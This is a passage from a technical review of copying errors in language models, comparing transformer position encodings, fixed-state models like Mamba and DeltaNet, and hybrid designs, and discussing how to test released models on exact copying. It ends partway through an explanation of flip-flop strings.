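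The researchers fixed the four periods in this design and trained all the other parameters, rounding the inputs and weights of the linear layers to eight bits. In the run they plotted, the loss hardly changed for about 40,000 updates and then dropped sharply.

This plateau is a reason for some caution about the comparison in the table. The researchers trained the value-rotation models at full learning rate until their smoothed loss fell below 0.0001, but began reducing the learning rate for the standard models if progress stalled at any point after 50,000 updates. If a standard model was on a long plateau, its training could have ended before it learned to stop.

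### The collapse at 5,005

The value-rotation models copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters perfectly, for all three string types and all three seeds. From 2,008 to 5,000 letters, average accuracy was 98.0% on random letters, 99.6% on runs and 99.8% on a single repeated letter. Accuracy sometimes dipped, and one model fell to 44% on random letters at one length. Longer strings cause little trouble in this range because they contain no new angles. Each head has used all its directions within the first 13 letters, so only the combinations are new.

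Accuracy dropped sharply just past 5,005 letters. At 5,008, the next length tested, it was 0.35% on random letters and 25% on runs. From there to 10,000 letters, the models produced only one correct copy in 180,000 attempts on random letters.

The collapse comes at 2.5 times the training length, where the remainders start to repeat. This is good evidence that the models find source letters by their remainders, because a model that matched context would not be expected to fail there. An even stronger test would be to replace the period of 13 with 17, which should move the collapse to 6,545.

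Single-letter strings gave mixed results past the limit. The three models scored 73%, 91% and 3% at 5,008 letters, and averaged 42%, 12% and 2% from there to 10,000. Confusing one b with another does no harm, but confusing a letter with the end-of-source marker does. In a string of 5,008 letters, that marker is at offset 5,009 and has the same remainders as the fourth letter. A model that used only remainders and the latest letter would be in the same state after 3 letters, when it must continue, as after 5,008, when it must stop. The two models that usually got both decisions right must have used other information, which Guo and colleagues don't identify.

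### Value rotation in full language models

Large models already use value rotation, but with RoPE's usual range of rotation speeds instead of prime periods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released model in which each stored vector is both key and value. Rotating the keys therefore rotates the values too, so the developers apply the opposite rotation to 64 dimensions of each output to make it depend on relative distance. They added this step to correct a side effect of sharing the vectors, not to improve copying.

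García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, tested value rotation on its own by training GPT-2-style models of 124 and 354 million parameters with and without it. Within the training context of 1,024 tokens, it slightly lowered the larger model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.64 to 15.52. At 2,048 tokens, it lowered perplexity from 293 to 134, a large improvement but still a very poor result. It also helped the models retrieve items from texts of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. *RoVE* did not test exact copying.

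According to Guo and colleagues, combining prime-period value rotation with ordinary RoPE is untested, as is its effect on tasks that depend on what the values mean. The number of heads is unlikely to be an obstacle, since adding periods of 17 and 19 would extend the range from 5,005 offsets to more than 1.6 million. Finding the markers may be harder, because the copying experiments always put one special token before the source and another before the copy. A passage that someone asks a chatbot to repeat can begin anywhere, so the model would have to learn which tokens to count from.

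It is also unclear whether the values need to rotate. The successful models rotate values and use prime periods, while the RoPE baseline does neither, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether attention scores could use the same remainders equally well.

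## Comparing transformers with state-space models

When a transformer miscopies a letter, the letter is still in its memory, but the model has failed to retrieve it. A model with a fixed-size state can also fail because its state no longer holds the letter.

Transformers and state-space models differ in how much they can store, how easily they learn to copy, and how well they copy strings longer than those in training. Fixed-state models sometimes do better on these longer strings.

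### How many letters fit in a fixed state

Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit on storage by counting. Once a fixed-state model has processed the copy marker, everything it has kept about the source is in its state. If it always writes its most probable token, the state determines the entire copy. Two source strings that lead to the same state therefore get the same copy, which is wrong for at least one of them. A state of *B* bits has at most 2^*B* values, so for random strings of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D*,

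$$P(\text{exact match}) \le \frac{2^B}{D^L}.$$

To copy every string of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D* perfectly, a state-space model needs a state of at least *L* log₂ *D* bits. A random letter carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so 1,000 letters need about 4,700. Each missing bit halves the largest share of strings the model can copy, so a state that is ten bits too small can copy at most one string in 1,024.

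Few practical models come near this limit. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits, enough for 6,800 random letters. The Mamba model that Jelassi and colleagues trained has a state of more than 786,000 numbers, since each of its 24 layers keeps 32 numbers for every unit of a width of at least 1,024. The layers can be counted together because Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that a stack of fixed-state layers behaves like a single layer with as many bits as all of them combined. Yet this Mamba model failed on strings of well under 1,000 letters.

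### Why the usable capacity is smaller

A state can't use all its bits, because the items stored in it interfere with one another. Linear attention shows how. Ordinary attention, also known as softmax attention, exponentiates its match scores, so weak matches get almost no weight. Linear attention leaves out the exponential. It can then add each token's key and value to a single matrix *M* and discard the token:

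$$M = \sum_i k_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{output} = M^\top q = \sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

If all the keys are perpendicular to each other, a query that equals one key retrieves exactly the value stored with it. But only *d* keys can be perpendicular to each other in *d* dimensions. With more than *d* keys, every retrieval also returns a little of the other values, and this noise grows with the number of stored tokens.

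Repeated keys cause a further problem. Suppose the keys are pairs of letters and the source is g h r g h t. Plain linear attention stores both r and t under "g h" and returns a mixture of the two. DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, uses the delta rule, which subtracts what the state currently returns for a key before writing the new value. At full strength, this update replaces r with t, so the third letter of the copy is t instead of r. Like a context-matching transformer, both models need longer contexts or position information to distinguish the two occurrences of "g h".

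Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the usable capacity by training single-layer models to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. They scored the copies under teacher forcing and froze the state once copying began, so the copied tokens couldn't displace the source. Across six kinds of linear attention, a state of *S* numbers supported about *S*/30 correctly copied tokens. Each token carries 12 bits, so the models used roughly 0.4 bits per number. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,700 of these tokens by the counting bound, but the measured rule gives about 33.

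The rule held reasonably well at a larger scale. With 131,072 numbers in the state and a vocabulary of 32,000, plain linear attention predicted 91.4% of 4,096 random tokens correctly and DeltaNet 90.4%. Both stored about one token per 35 numbers, which is again a little over 0.4 bits per number. At this rate, Jelassi and colleagues' Mamba model would have room for about 67,000 random letters. Mamba isn't one of the six architectures, but the margin is so large that it's unlikely to have failed for lack of space.

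Models with states of equal size can still differ in how much they store. Two of the six models use forget gates that make each channel of the state fade at its own rate. One of them, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), copied only 48.5% of the 4,096 tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that 44% of its channels lost half their contents in less than one token step, leaving about 72 of every 128 channels for long-term storage. Models with one gate per head learned to keep almost everything and scored 84% and 88%.

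### A formula for interference

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains how interference limits recall. In the paper's task, a model receives a list of key–value pairs and must return the value for a given key. The researchers examined a simplified, linear Mamba layer trained on this task and found that it acts as an induction head. A short convolution joins each token to the one before it, and the state then stores the token with its predecessor as the key. When the researchers removed the convolution, recall failed completely.

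Suppose the state has *S* numbers for storing values and holds *m* facts. The correct value gets a score of about 1. The other facts add noise with a standard deviation of about √(*m*/*S*), because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. The correct value must outscore the noise on every one of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary, and the largest of *V* random draws from a bell curve is around √(2 ln *V*) standard deviations above the mean. The chance of correct recall is therefore roughly

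$$P(\text{recall}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{S}{m}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

With a vocabulary of 8,192, the second term is 4.25. The formula then gives 40% accuracy with 16 numbers per fact, 92% with 32 and 99.99% with 64. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that linear-attention models with this vocabulary retrieved about one fact per 32 numbers, which agrees well with the formula. The models' accuracy also fell smoothly as the number of facts increased, as expected from interference.

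The formula attributes both common and rare errors to the same cause. Halving the number of facts from one per 32 numbers to one per 64 cuts the predicted error rate from 8% to less than one in 10,000. If the formula is accurate at such low error rates, researchers can study an overloaded state to learn what causes rare mistakes in a lightly loaded one. Errors from other causes, such as a badly learned key, wouldn't follow the formula.

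Koren and colleagues trained each configuration several times and reported the best run, because they were measuring how much a state can hold, not how often training succeeds. The theory covers the linear layer. Full Mamba followed a curve of the same shape after the researchers fitted a constant, and could hold up to about twice as many facts. In models with several layers, accuracy depended on the total state across layers, which supports adding up the layers' capacities. Recalling facts is somewhat easier than copying in one respect, because the task supplies unique keys, while a copying model must construct its own.

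### Learning to use the state

In early experiments, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. An LSTM of 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train, didn't learn the task. With strings of at most 30 letters, the LSTM did learn, but it needed 100 times as many examples as the transformer, while Mamba needed only ten times as many.

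A string of 300 letters takes 1,410 bits, so limited storage doesn't explain the growing gap. The tuning results fit this view. The researchers tried Mamba with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 state numbers per unit of width, and 32 worked best. If storage had been the problem, the larger states should have helped.

The size of the gap also depends on the transformer's position encoding. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) gave models of 150 to 160 million parameters a string of up to 100 tokens followed by two tokens from it, and asked for the three tokens that came next in the string. Transformers with RoPE position encoding learned this lookup from much less data than Mamba or Mamba2, but transformers without position encoding (NoPE) needed about as much data as the state-space models. Part of the transformers' advantage therefore comes from position information. Unlike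 in Jelassi and colleagues' tuning results, larger states helped both Mamba versions, but even with the largest states they remained behind the RoPE transformer.

Jelassi and colleagues also compared released Pythia transformers and Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families had trained on the same text collection with the same tokenizer, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting text. The researchers put two copies of a passage in the prompt, followed by the first word of a third, and had the model continue. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied web text far better than the largest Mamba. When the researchers shuffled the words, the largest Mamba scored zero on passages of 300 tokens.

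Phone-book lookup gave a similar result. The prompt contained a list of random names and phone numbers, two worked examples, and the name of the person whose number the model had to give. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba. These tests from early 2024 show that Pythia and Mamba models differ greatly in retrieval despite similar training, but they don't show whether the Mamba models had too little memory or hadn't learned to use it.

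Lindqvist and Orvieto's copy training helps to separate the two explanations. On passages of 2,048 tokens, their pretrained transformer predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens. A DeltaNet of about 340 million parameters, pretrained on the same web text, predicted 56%, though it could guess about half without the source. After copy training on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored 99.8% at that length with the same state size, so its pretraining had left most of the available capacity unused.

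Ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn long-distance copying. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for rare pairs of tokens that had already occurred in the same context, since the earlier occurrence helps predict the second token. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed such a pair. Fixed-state models did clearly worse than the transformer on these tokens but about as well on the rest, so a model can have a good overall score and still be poor at retrieval.

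The researchers then made retrieval more important in pretraining by repeating sentences within the training text and giving extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. When they did this throughout training, KDA's average score on two tests of extracting facts from documents rose from 21.0% to 48.9%, though its general text prediction got modestly worse. An ordinarily trained transformer scored 52.1%, and making the same changes during only the last fifth of training raised the transformer's score to 65.4%.

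### Different winners beyond the training length

Experiments on longer strings disagree about which architecture does better.

| Study | Task | Training limit | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | copy random letters | 50 letters | Mamba and LSTM drop to zero almost at once; transformers decline more gradually |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto | copy web text, teacher-forced | 4,096 tokens | RoPE transformer: 3% at 8,192; DeltaNet: 62% at 16,384 |
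| Pantazopoulos and colleagues | look up three tokens | 100 tokens | Mamba2 does better than a RoPE transformer and about as well as NoPE |

Much of the disagreement comes from the position encoding. In the other two studies, the transformers that lost to fixed-state models used RoPE, which was also the weakest encoding in Jelassi and colleagues' comparison. RoPE uses rotation angles that become unfamiliar to the model with distance, and DeltaNet has no such angles. On passages of 8,192 tokens, the RoPE transformer scored 3%, lower even than the 22% that the copy-trained DeltaNet scored without any source to copy. The unfamiliar positions probably disrupted the transformer's predictions in general, not just its retrieval.

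Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining gap. Jelassi and colleagues counted only perfect copies on longer strings, so Mamba could have scored zero even with fairly high accuracy on individual letters. DeltaNet's 62% would also count as zero by that standard because its passage contained thousands of errors.

Mamba's failure just past 50 letters still needs an explanation. A 60-letter string takes only 47 more bits to store than a 50-letter one. The string and its copy take 123 tokens, well within the 420-token windows used in training, but the model had never had to keep more than 50 letters from a single string. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of efficient attention methods, suggests that the way a state changes over time may not extrapolate to longer dependencies, but describes the theory of such failures as limited.

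Further training can extend the range. After Lindqvist and Orvieto trained DeltaNet on passages of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, it predicted 98% of the copied tokens at 16,384 and 77% at 32,768. The model has 20 layers of 131,072 state numbers each. At one token per 35 numbers, it could hold about 75,000 tokens if the layers divided the storage perfectly, so even 32,768 tokens may fit.

Fixed-state models extrapolate well when they don't have to store the whole string. In the lookup task that Jelassi and colleagues also used to compare encodings, the query came before the string, so a model only had to remember the query and look for a match. Fixed-state models extrapolated perfectly and beat the ALiBi and NoPE transformers. When the query came last, a model had to remember the whole string because the query could be about any part of it, and Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond the training length.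 LSTMs have a similar advantage on flip-flop strings, where a model only has to remember the last stored bit.

### Adding attention to a fixed state

Hybrid models combine fixed-state layers with attention layers. In Pantazopoulos and colleagues' lookup task, the hybrids needed about a tenth of the data that pure state-space models did, and they learned faster than the RoPE transformer. After training on strings of 100 tokens, they were nearly perfect on longer strings and got worse only at about ten times that length. Their attention layers used RoPE, so RoPE alone doesn't prevent extrapolation. These results are for the hybrids with the most attention layers, and the task required returning only three tokens, which is much less demanding than copying a whole string.

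The hybrids also handled repeated queries better. The researchers placed up to ten copies of the two-token query in a string, each followed by different tokens, and accepted any of the continuations. Mamba2 often returned none of them, while a hybrid that alternated the two kinds of layer made the fewest errors. Because copying allows only one correct continuation, the test shows whether a model can find a match, but not whether it can choose the right one, which is harder.

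Attention retained an advantage when the model had to report where a token was. In a second task, Pantazopoulos and colleagues showed models 200 tokens and asked for the position of one of them. RoPE transformers needed about seven million examples to reach 95% accuracy, and hybrids needed about 12 million. Pure state-space models didn't reach that accuracy within 20 million examples, however large their state. They learned positions at the beginning and end of the string first, and learned those in the middle slowly. A hybrid that is good at context matching may therefore still have trouble with position matching.

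Cooper and colleagues gave a theoretical account of how state-space and attention layers can complement each other. One of their tasks, selective copying, requires a model to find the most recent number in the text and return the token that many places back. In their construction, a state-space layer stores the number and an attention layer uses it to retrieve the right token. They proved that a small model with modest memory can do the task this way. State-space layers alone need a large state, and attention layers with a limited window need windows that together reach far enough back. Ordinary attention covers the whole text, so for a standard transformer the result about windows concerns memory use rather than the ability to do the task.

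This division of labour would suit copying, where the distance to the next letter to copy depends on the length of the source. A fixed-state layer could count the source letters and pass the count to an attention layer. On selective copying, Cooper and colleagues' trained hybrids matched or beat pure models with up to six times as many parameters. The researchers didn't test whether hybrids learn to copy whole strings by counting.

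Some evidence suggests that they might not, because the wrong layer can learn to do the task during training. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of keys and values with lengths up to 25. One task was to recall the value for a key, and the other was to give the last digit of the sum of all the values. The table shows accuracy at three lengths for models trained on one task at a time. Guessing scores 10% on the sums.

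| Model | Recall, 25 | Recall, 50 | Recall, 100 | Sum, 25 | Sum, 50 | Sum, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 99% | 80% | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| LSTM | 83% | 53% | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid with both in each block | 100% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The LSTM could add sequences of any tested length, but the hybrid lost that ability even though it contained an LSTM. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the attention layers learning shortcuts that work only at training lengths. They then trained hybrids on both tasks together, but kept the attention layers switched off until the LSTM had learned to keep the running total. These hybrids scored above 90% on sequences three times the training length. Counting source letters also requires keeping a running total, so hybrids for copying might benefit from the same schedule.

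In released hybrids, attention seems to do all the exact retrieval. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, which has three DeltaNet-type layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs Mamba and attention side by side. They had each model process a short dictionary or list, deleted either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the fixed state, and then asked for an item. The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy with only the keys and values, but scored zero with only the fixed state, even on very short lists.

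When the context included an instruction to answer in a particular language, the models mostly followed it when they had only the fixed state, but almost never when they had only the attention memory. When the researchers combined the attention memory from one context with the fixed state from another, the models returned the value from the first context in the language requested by the second in at least 99% of cases.

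Deleting half of a model's memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, which may explain part of the collapse. The swap is stronger evidence, because both halves come from complete contexts. Neither experiment shows that the fixed state cannot retrieve exactly. Lindqvist and Orvieto's DeltaNet, which had no attention layers, copied thousands of tokens with a similar kind of state. A hybrid can lower its training loss by using attention for retrieval, so its fixed-state layers may never learn to retrieve. If so, copying errors in these hybrids probably originate in the attention layers, as they do in transformers.

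### Conditions for a fair comparison

Models with the same number of parameters can use very different amounts of memory. If the softmax transformer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's study stores keys and values at its full width of 1,024, each token takes 2,048 numbers per layer. DeltaNet's entire state in a layer takes as much memory as 64 of those tokens. For a source of 4,096 tokens, the transformer would therefore use 64 times as much memory as DeltaNet before it writes any of the copy. Researchers should report both parameter count and memory size, since comparing models at equal parameters is a different test from comparing them at equal memory. For fixed-state models, they should also check how much of the state retains information, since KDA's gates left almost half of its channels useless for long-term storage.

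Parameter counts need to match as closely as possible. Jelassi and colleagues' LSTM was a quarter the size of their other models, so its failure at 300 letters is weaker evidence about the architecture. Lindqvist and Orvieto didn't match parameter counts exactly because some update rules need extra weights, but in their recall experiments, changing the number of parameters had little effect when state size was fixed.

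To compare how quickly models learn, researchers can give each the same examples and record how many it needs. To compare storage or extrapolation, they must first train every model until it copies well within the training range, or slow learning will look like poor memory. Jelassi and colleagues did this before testing longer strings. Both architectures must also get the same tuning and any extra help, such as repeated sentences in pretraining. Jelassi and colleagues, however, tried several learning rates for Mamba and the LSTM but only one for the transformers, which makes the transformers' faster learning more convincing.

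The comparison also needs to include transformers with different position encodings. Researchers who test only RoPE on long strings can mistake a weakness of the encoding for a weakness of attention, while testing only Hard-ALiBi can make attention seem more robust than it is in most released transformers.

Researchers should report both exact match and token accuracy. After copy training, DeltaNet's token accuracy at 4,096 tokens is 99.8%, close to the transformer's 100%. But if errors are independent, DeltaNet would copy only about one passage in 3,600 without a mistake, while the transformer would copy them all. Token accuracy is better for measuring how much a state holds, and exact match is better for deciding whether someone can rely on the copy. Researchers who report only the best of several training runs, as Koren and colleagues did to measure capacity, should also report the average,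 because someone who trains a model once is unlikely to get the best run.

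## Testing released language models

People who test a released model usually know its context window but not which strings it learned to copy in training. If the model miscopies a 2,000-letter string that easily fits in the window, they often can't tell whether the string is much longer than any it copied in training or within the range of lengths it copied. That range can also differ between kinds of string, because a model may have copied many long documents but never a run of 300 b's.

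Testers would be guessing if they attributed every copying failure to poor length extrapolation. A better approach is to keep the length fixed and change the kind of string. If a model copies one kind of 1,000-letter string and fails on another, length alone can't explain the failure. When the weights are public, testers can also fine-tune the model on strings of known lengths, though they still won't know what it copied before the fine-tuning.

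### Random and repeated strings of equal length

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. At each length, every model had to copy 50 random strings, 50 strings with runs averaging about 100 letters, and 50 strings of a single repeated letter. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long repetitive ones.

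Given 300 identical letters to copy, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one recorded case, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third. Over the whole test it gave 112 empty replies. It gave 43 on strings with long runs (17% of those strings), 69 on single-letter strings (28%) and none on random strings. An empty reply isn't evidence that the model retrieved a wrong letter, because the model may have written the end marker immediately or the service may have dropped the output.

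The random strings are a useful control because they came with the same instructions and output limit. The models could evidently follow the instructions and write 3,000 letters.

These results are encouraging for copying a single hash or key. Fewer than one in 1,000 random 40-digit hexadecimal hashes contains a repeated five-digit stretch, so context matching should nearly always work. But 50 strings per length are too few to detect a failure rate of one in 1,000, and each prompt contained only one string. A server log may contain dozens of identifiers that begin the same way, which makes context matching ambiguous even if each identifier looks random by itself.

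Wen and colleagues varied repetition more gradually in their repeated-block test. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus 1,000-symbol strings made of repeated blocks of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols, with 2% to 25% of the symbols flipped. Each model copied 50 strings for each of 16 combinations of block length and flip rate, which left 32% to 92% of the blocks intact. Accuracy fell as repetition increased for all three models at every block length, even though string length stayed the same.

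### Longer binary strings and lists

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes with string length in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-plus. They divided the strings into five length bands: 128–255, 256–511, 512–1,023, 1,024–2,047 and 2,048–4,095 symbols. Each band had 50 recursive-flip strings and 50 imbalanced strings, in which each symbol had a 95% chance of being "a". Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%.

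Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a copying rule that works only for a certain range of lengths. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a constant error rate per symbol would also lower accuracy on longer strings. Strings in the longest band are about 16 times as long as those in the shortest, so at a constant error rate, a model that copied 95% of the shortest strings correctly would copy only about 44% of the longest.

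If errors are independent, a model that correctly copies half of all 3,000-symbol strings makes about one error per 4,300 symbols. At that rate, it would miscopy a 40-symbol string about once in 110 attempts, which would be far too often for software that handles thousands of identifiers. This estimate doesn't apply to real hashes, however, because they are much less repetitive than these strings.

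The second task, which was closer to everyday work, was to turn a comma-separated series of 200, 300, 400 or 500 measurements into a Python list. There were 50 series of each length, and all five models again failed on a substantial share. Each series repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values exactly, so a list of 500 values might contain five different numbers repeated 100 times. To copy such a series, a model mainly has to stop at the right point. A list with one cycle too many counts as a failure, just like a list with an altered measurement.

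The test therefore shows a risk for data that repeats exactly, such as rows of default settings or the output of an idle sensor. It is weaker evidence of risk for noisy measurements, where successive values usually differ, which helps the model track its position in the sequence.

Too little training on copying could explain these failures, so Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with public weights. They trained it on the same imbalanced strings, up to about 1,000 symbols long, that they had used for their own pretrained models. The fine-tuned model still failed to copy reliably. Test strings in the two longest bands were longer than the fine-tuning strings, so errors there could reflect a failure to generalize to longer strings.

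Results from their own RoPE models suggest another reason, which is that fine-tuning on one kind of string may not enable a model to copy another reliably, even at a familiar length. After the same fine-tuning, these models copied nearly all imbalanced strings of about 1,000 symbols but fewer than 25% of recursive-flip strings of that length. This may also apply to Qwen3-8B, which uses the same general design.

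Wen and colleagues compare the released models with their 1.4-billion-parameter 2D-RoPE model, which they describe as nearly perfect on recursive-flip strings. But they report its accuracy at about 1,000 symbols as 100% in one table and 66% in another, so the size of its advantage over the released models is uncertain.

### Decimal constants in code

Programmers sometimes ask a model to put a list of supplied constants into a script. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* with 11 open-weight models and lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers. Each number had 28 digits, and the model had to assign each number to a separate variable. They used two prompts and ran every model 100 times for each combination of prompt and list length.

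| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs | Average share of numbers found | Most numbers found in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 909 of 2,200 | 63.5% | 100 |
| 300 | 0 of 2,200 | 15.7% | 269 |
| 500 | 0 of 2,200 | 7.1% | 271 |

The last column suggests that an output limit caused many of the failures on longer lists. The best runs, both by gpt-oss-120b, found about 270 numbers whether the list had 300 or 500. The smaller gpt-oss-20b found similar numbers in its best runs, 265 and 259. If errors in copying had stopped the models, the best results would be unlikely to match so closely. Haque and colleagues also suspect a limit but didn't analyse the raw outputs, so they couldn't confirm it.

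The results for 100 numbers are also odd. Six models never produced a perfect script, while the other five did so in 66.5% to 100% of runs. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 94.5% of runs, while a DeepSeek coding model with 236 billion never did. Differences in tokenization could explain this better than differences in copying ability. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes needs about 11 tokens for each of these numbers, while one that splits them into single digits needs 29. The same token limit could then stop some models at 100 numbers but not others.

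The output contained none of the numbers in 45% of runs with 300-number lists and 57% of runs with 500-number lists. The benchmark can't show whether the models lost track of the task, refused it, or received only part of the prompt because the software running them cut it off.

On the short lists, Llama 3.3 70B found 99.67% of the numbers on average, but only 66.5% of its scripts were perfect, so nearly every imperfect script lacked exactly one number. The model may have miscopied a digit, or it may have left off a final zero, which doesn't change the number's value. These results are the clearest warning for programmers, because a script with one wrong digit would still run and few reviewers would notice the error among 2,800 digits.

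The scoring program only checked that each number appeared somewhere in the output, so a model could get a perfect score with the numbers in the wrong order.

### Clauses, code snippets and keys

Users often want a model to find and copy a single passage from a long document. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from contracts, scientific articles, Python code and synthetic strings resembling the cryptographic keys used by OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login. Models of different families and sizes made frequent errors.

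In most errors, the model either replaced a token in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative or kept copying past the passage's end. In the contract and article tasks, the model also had to decide which passage the user wanted, so a low score can come from poor selection as well as poor copying. The key strings test copying more directly.

When a model's weights are public, researchers can measure how close it came to making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared the score Qwen3-8B gave the next source token with the highest score it gave any other token. When the model copied correctly, the source token usually scored much higher. When it substituted a wrong token, the correct one typically scored only slightly lower. When it kept copying past the point where it should have stopped, the next source token scored only slightly higher than the alternative. Testers could use these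 differences to find correct copies that almost failed, which would provide much more data than rare errors alone.

The researchers used the same observation to reduce errors. Their add-on, CopyGen, searches the source for the most recent part of the model's output, proposes a passage to copy, and checks it token by token. A small trained component adjusts the scores where the margin is narrow. Averaged over three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and all four tasks, CopyGen raised exact match by about 35% relative to ordinary generation. Because it locates the text by matching context, it may be less effective when the same passage occurs several times.

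### Copying more items than a model can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, studied counting in 205 models. They gave each model a list of identical items separated by a delimiter, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The typical model lost count at about 50 items, and none got past 627.

Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy a list of identical items into a tool call, the structured request a model writes to run another program. Both copied lists of up to a few hundred items exactly, but on longer lists they made errors like those in the counting test, where wrong answers were often round numbers or off by a round number such as 100. The test is relevant to AI agents, which pass data to programs through tool calls, though most real data is more varied.

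Counting broke down at shorter lengths than copying did. A model may therefore copy 200 items correctly but miscount them, so asking it for a count is a poor way to check its copy.

Dai and Fan included newer models in the counting test. Claude Fable 5, for example, counted correctly up to 317 items apart from a few isolated errors. Nobody appears to have repeated the copying tests by Wen and colleagues or Guo and colleagues on models released since, so those results may not describe the best current models.

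### Other causes of a failed copy

A tester who uses a model through an interface sees only the text that comes back. Several things besides retrieval can spoil it.

**Tokenization.** Guo and colleagues report that one OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 tokens of four letters each. One extra token therefore adds four letters to the copy, so testers should record the lengths of both source and copy in tokens as well as letters. Separating the symbols with spaces or commas can prevent merging, but the separator may affect the result. In Dai and Fan's counting test, one model managed 89 items with commas but only 19 with section signs.

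Wen and colleagues' imbalanced test had a related problem. The source had spaces between its letters so that each letter would be one token, but the instructions were both to copy exactly and to leave out spaces. The scoring ignored spaces, so a copy could earn full marks with or without them. But a model that left them out might write several letters as one token, and its copy would then no longer match the source token for token.

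Models that reason before answering can reach the output token limit before they finish the copy. For a 128-symbol imbalanced string, Wen and colleagues allowed 640 tokens. They ran Gemini at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek and Qwen with reasoning off, so the comparison between models also depends on these settings. Guo and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens and tested both GPT-5.5 and Gemini at two reasoning levels.

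The simplest way to check whether the token limit caused a failure is to record why each output ended and repeat the test with a higher limit. Dai and Fan did this for 16 reasoning models that had run out of tokens. Quadrupling the token limit raised the number of items the models could count by a median of only 12, so the limit wasn't the main obstacle. In their 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median number of items the models could count didn't change. Reasoning might affect copying differently, since a model can write a draft and compare it with the source.

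Scoring programs usually clean up the output before comparing it with the source. Wen and colleagues kept only the letters a and b. If a model wrote "Here is the exact copy:" before a perfect copy, the a in "exact" would cause the answer to be marked wrong. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the line of lowercase letters closest in length to the source. Their method tolerates an introduction but would reject a correct copy split over several lines. It could also overstate the model's accuracy if the model made several attempts, because it uses the correct length to choose among them. Testers should keep the raw outputs and read a sample of the failures.

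Refusals and badly formatted replies need their own category. In an earlier version of their study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan found that 501 of 9,797 replies contained no valid number. Some were blank, some repeated the prompt, and others contained stray formatting or reasoning. An exact-match score treats all of these as errors, but they don't show that the model retrieved from the wrong position.

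Some services offer a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. This would interfere with copying 300 b's, and Guo and colleagues switched it off for Qwen3.5. Companies may also add hidden instructions or alter the input before it reaches the model. Outside testers can't rule this out, but they can record the exact model version and date, and include random strings in every batch as a control.

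A chatbot that can run programs may copy text with a program instead of writing it token by token, so Dai and Fan disabled tools. Outside a test, a tool is often better, but only if the program can read the original data. If the data exists only in the prompt, the model must first copy it into the program and can make the same mistakes there. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping long lists in a separate file and having the model write code that loads the file. If the data has to be in the code, an ordinary program should compare it with the original, for example by checking the number of values and a checksum.

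## Copying mistakes within the training range

Mistakes on strings of lengths seen in training are usually too rare to collect in large numbers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, made them common without lengthening the strings. They reduced retrieval to a single bit and changed how often difficult strings occurred. The study introduced the term "attention glitch."

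### Remembering one bit

A flip-flop string, named after the electronic circuit that stores one bit, consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The model must store the bit after w (write) and ignore the bit after i (ignore), which is random. After r (read), the correct bit is the one that followed the latest w.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 | Pair 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
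| Instruction and bit | w 1 | i 0 | r 1 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r **?** |
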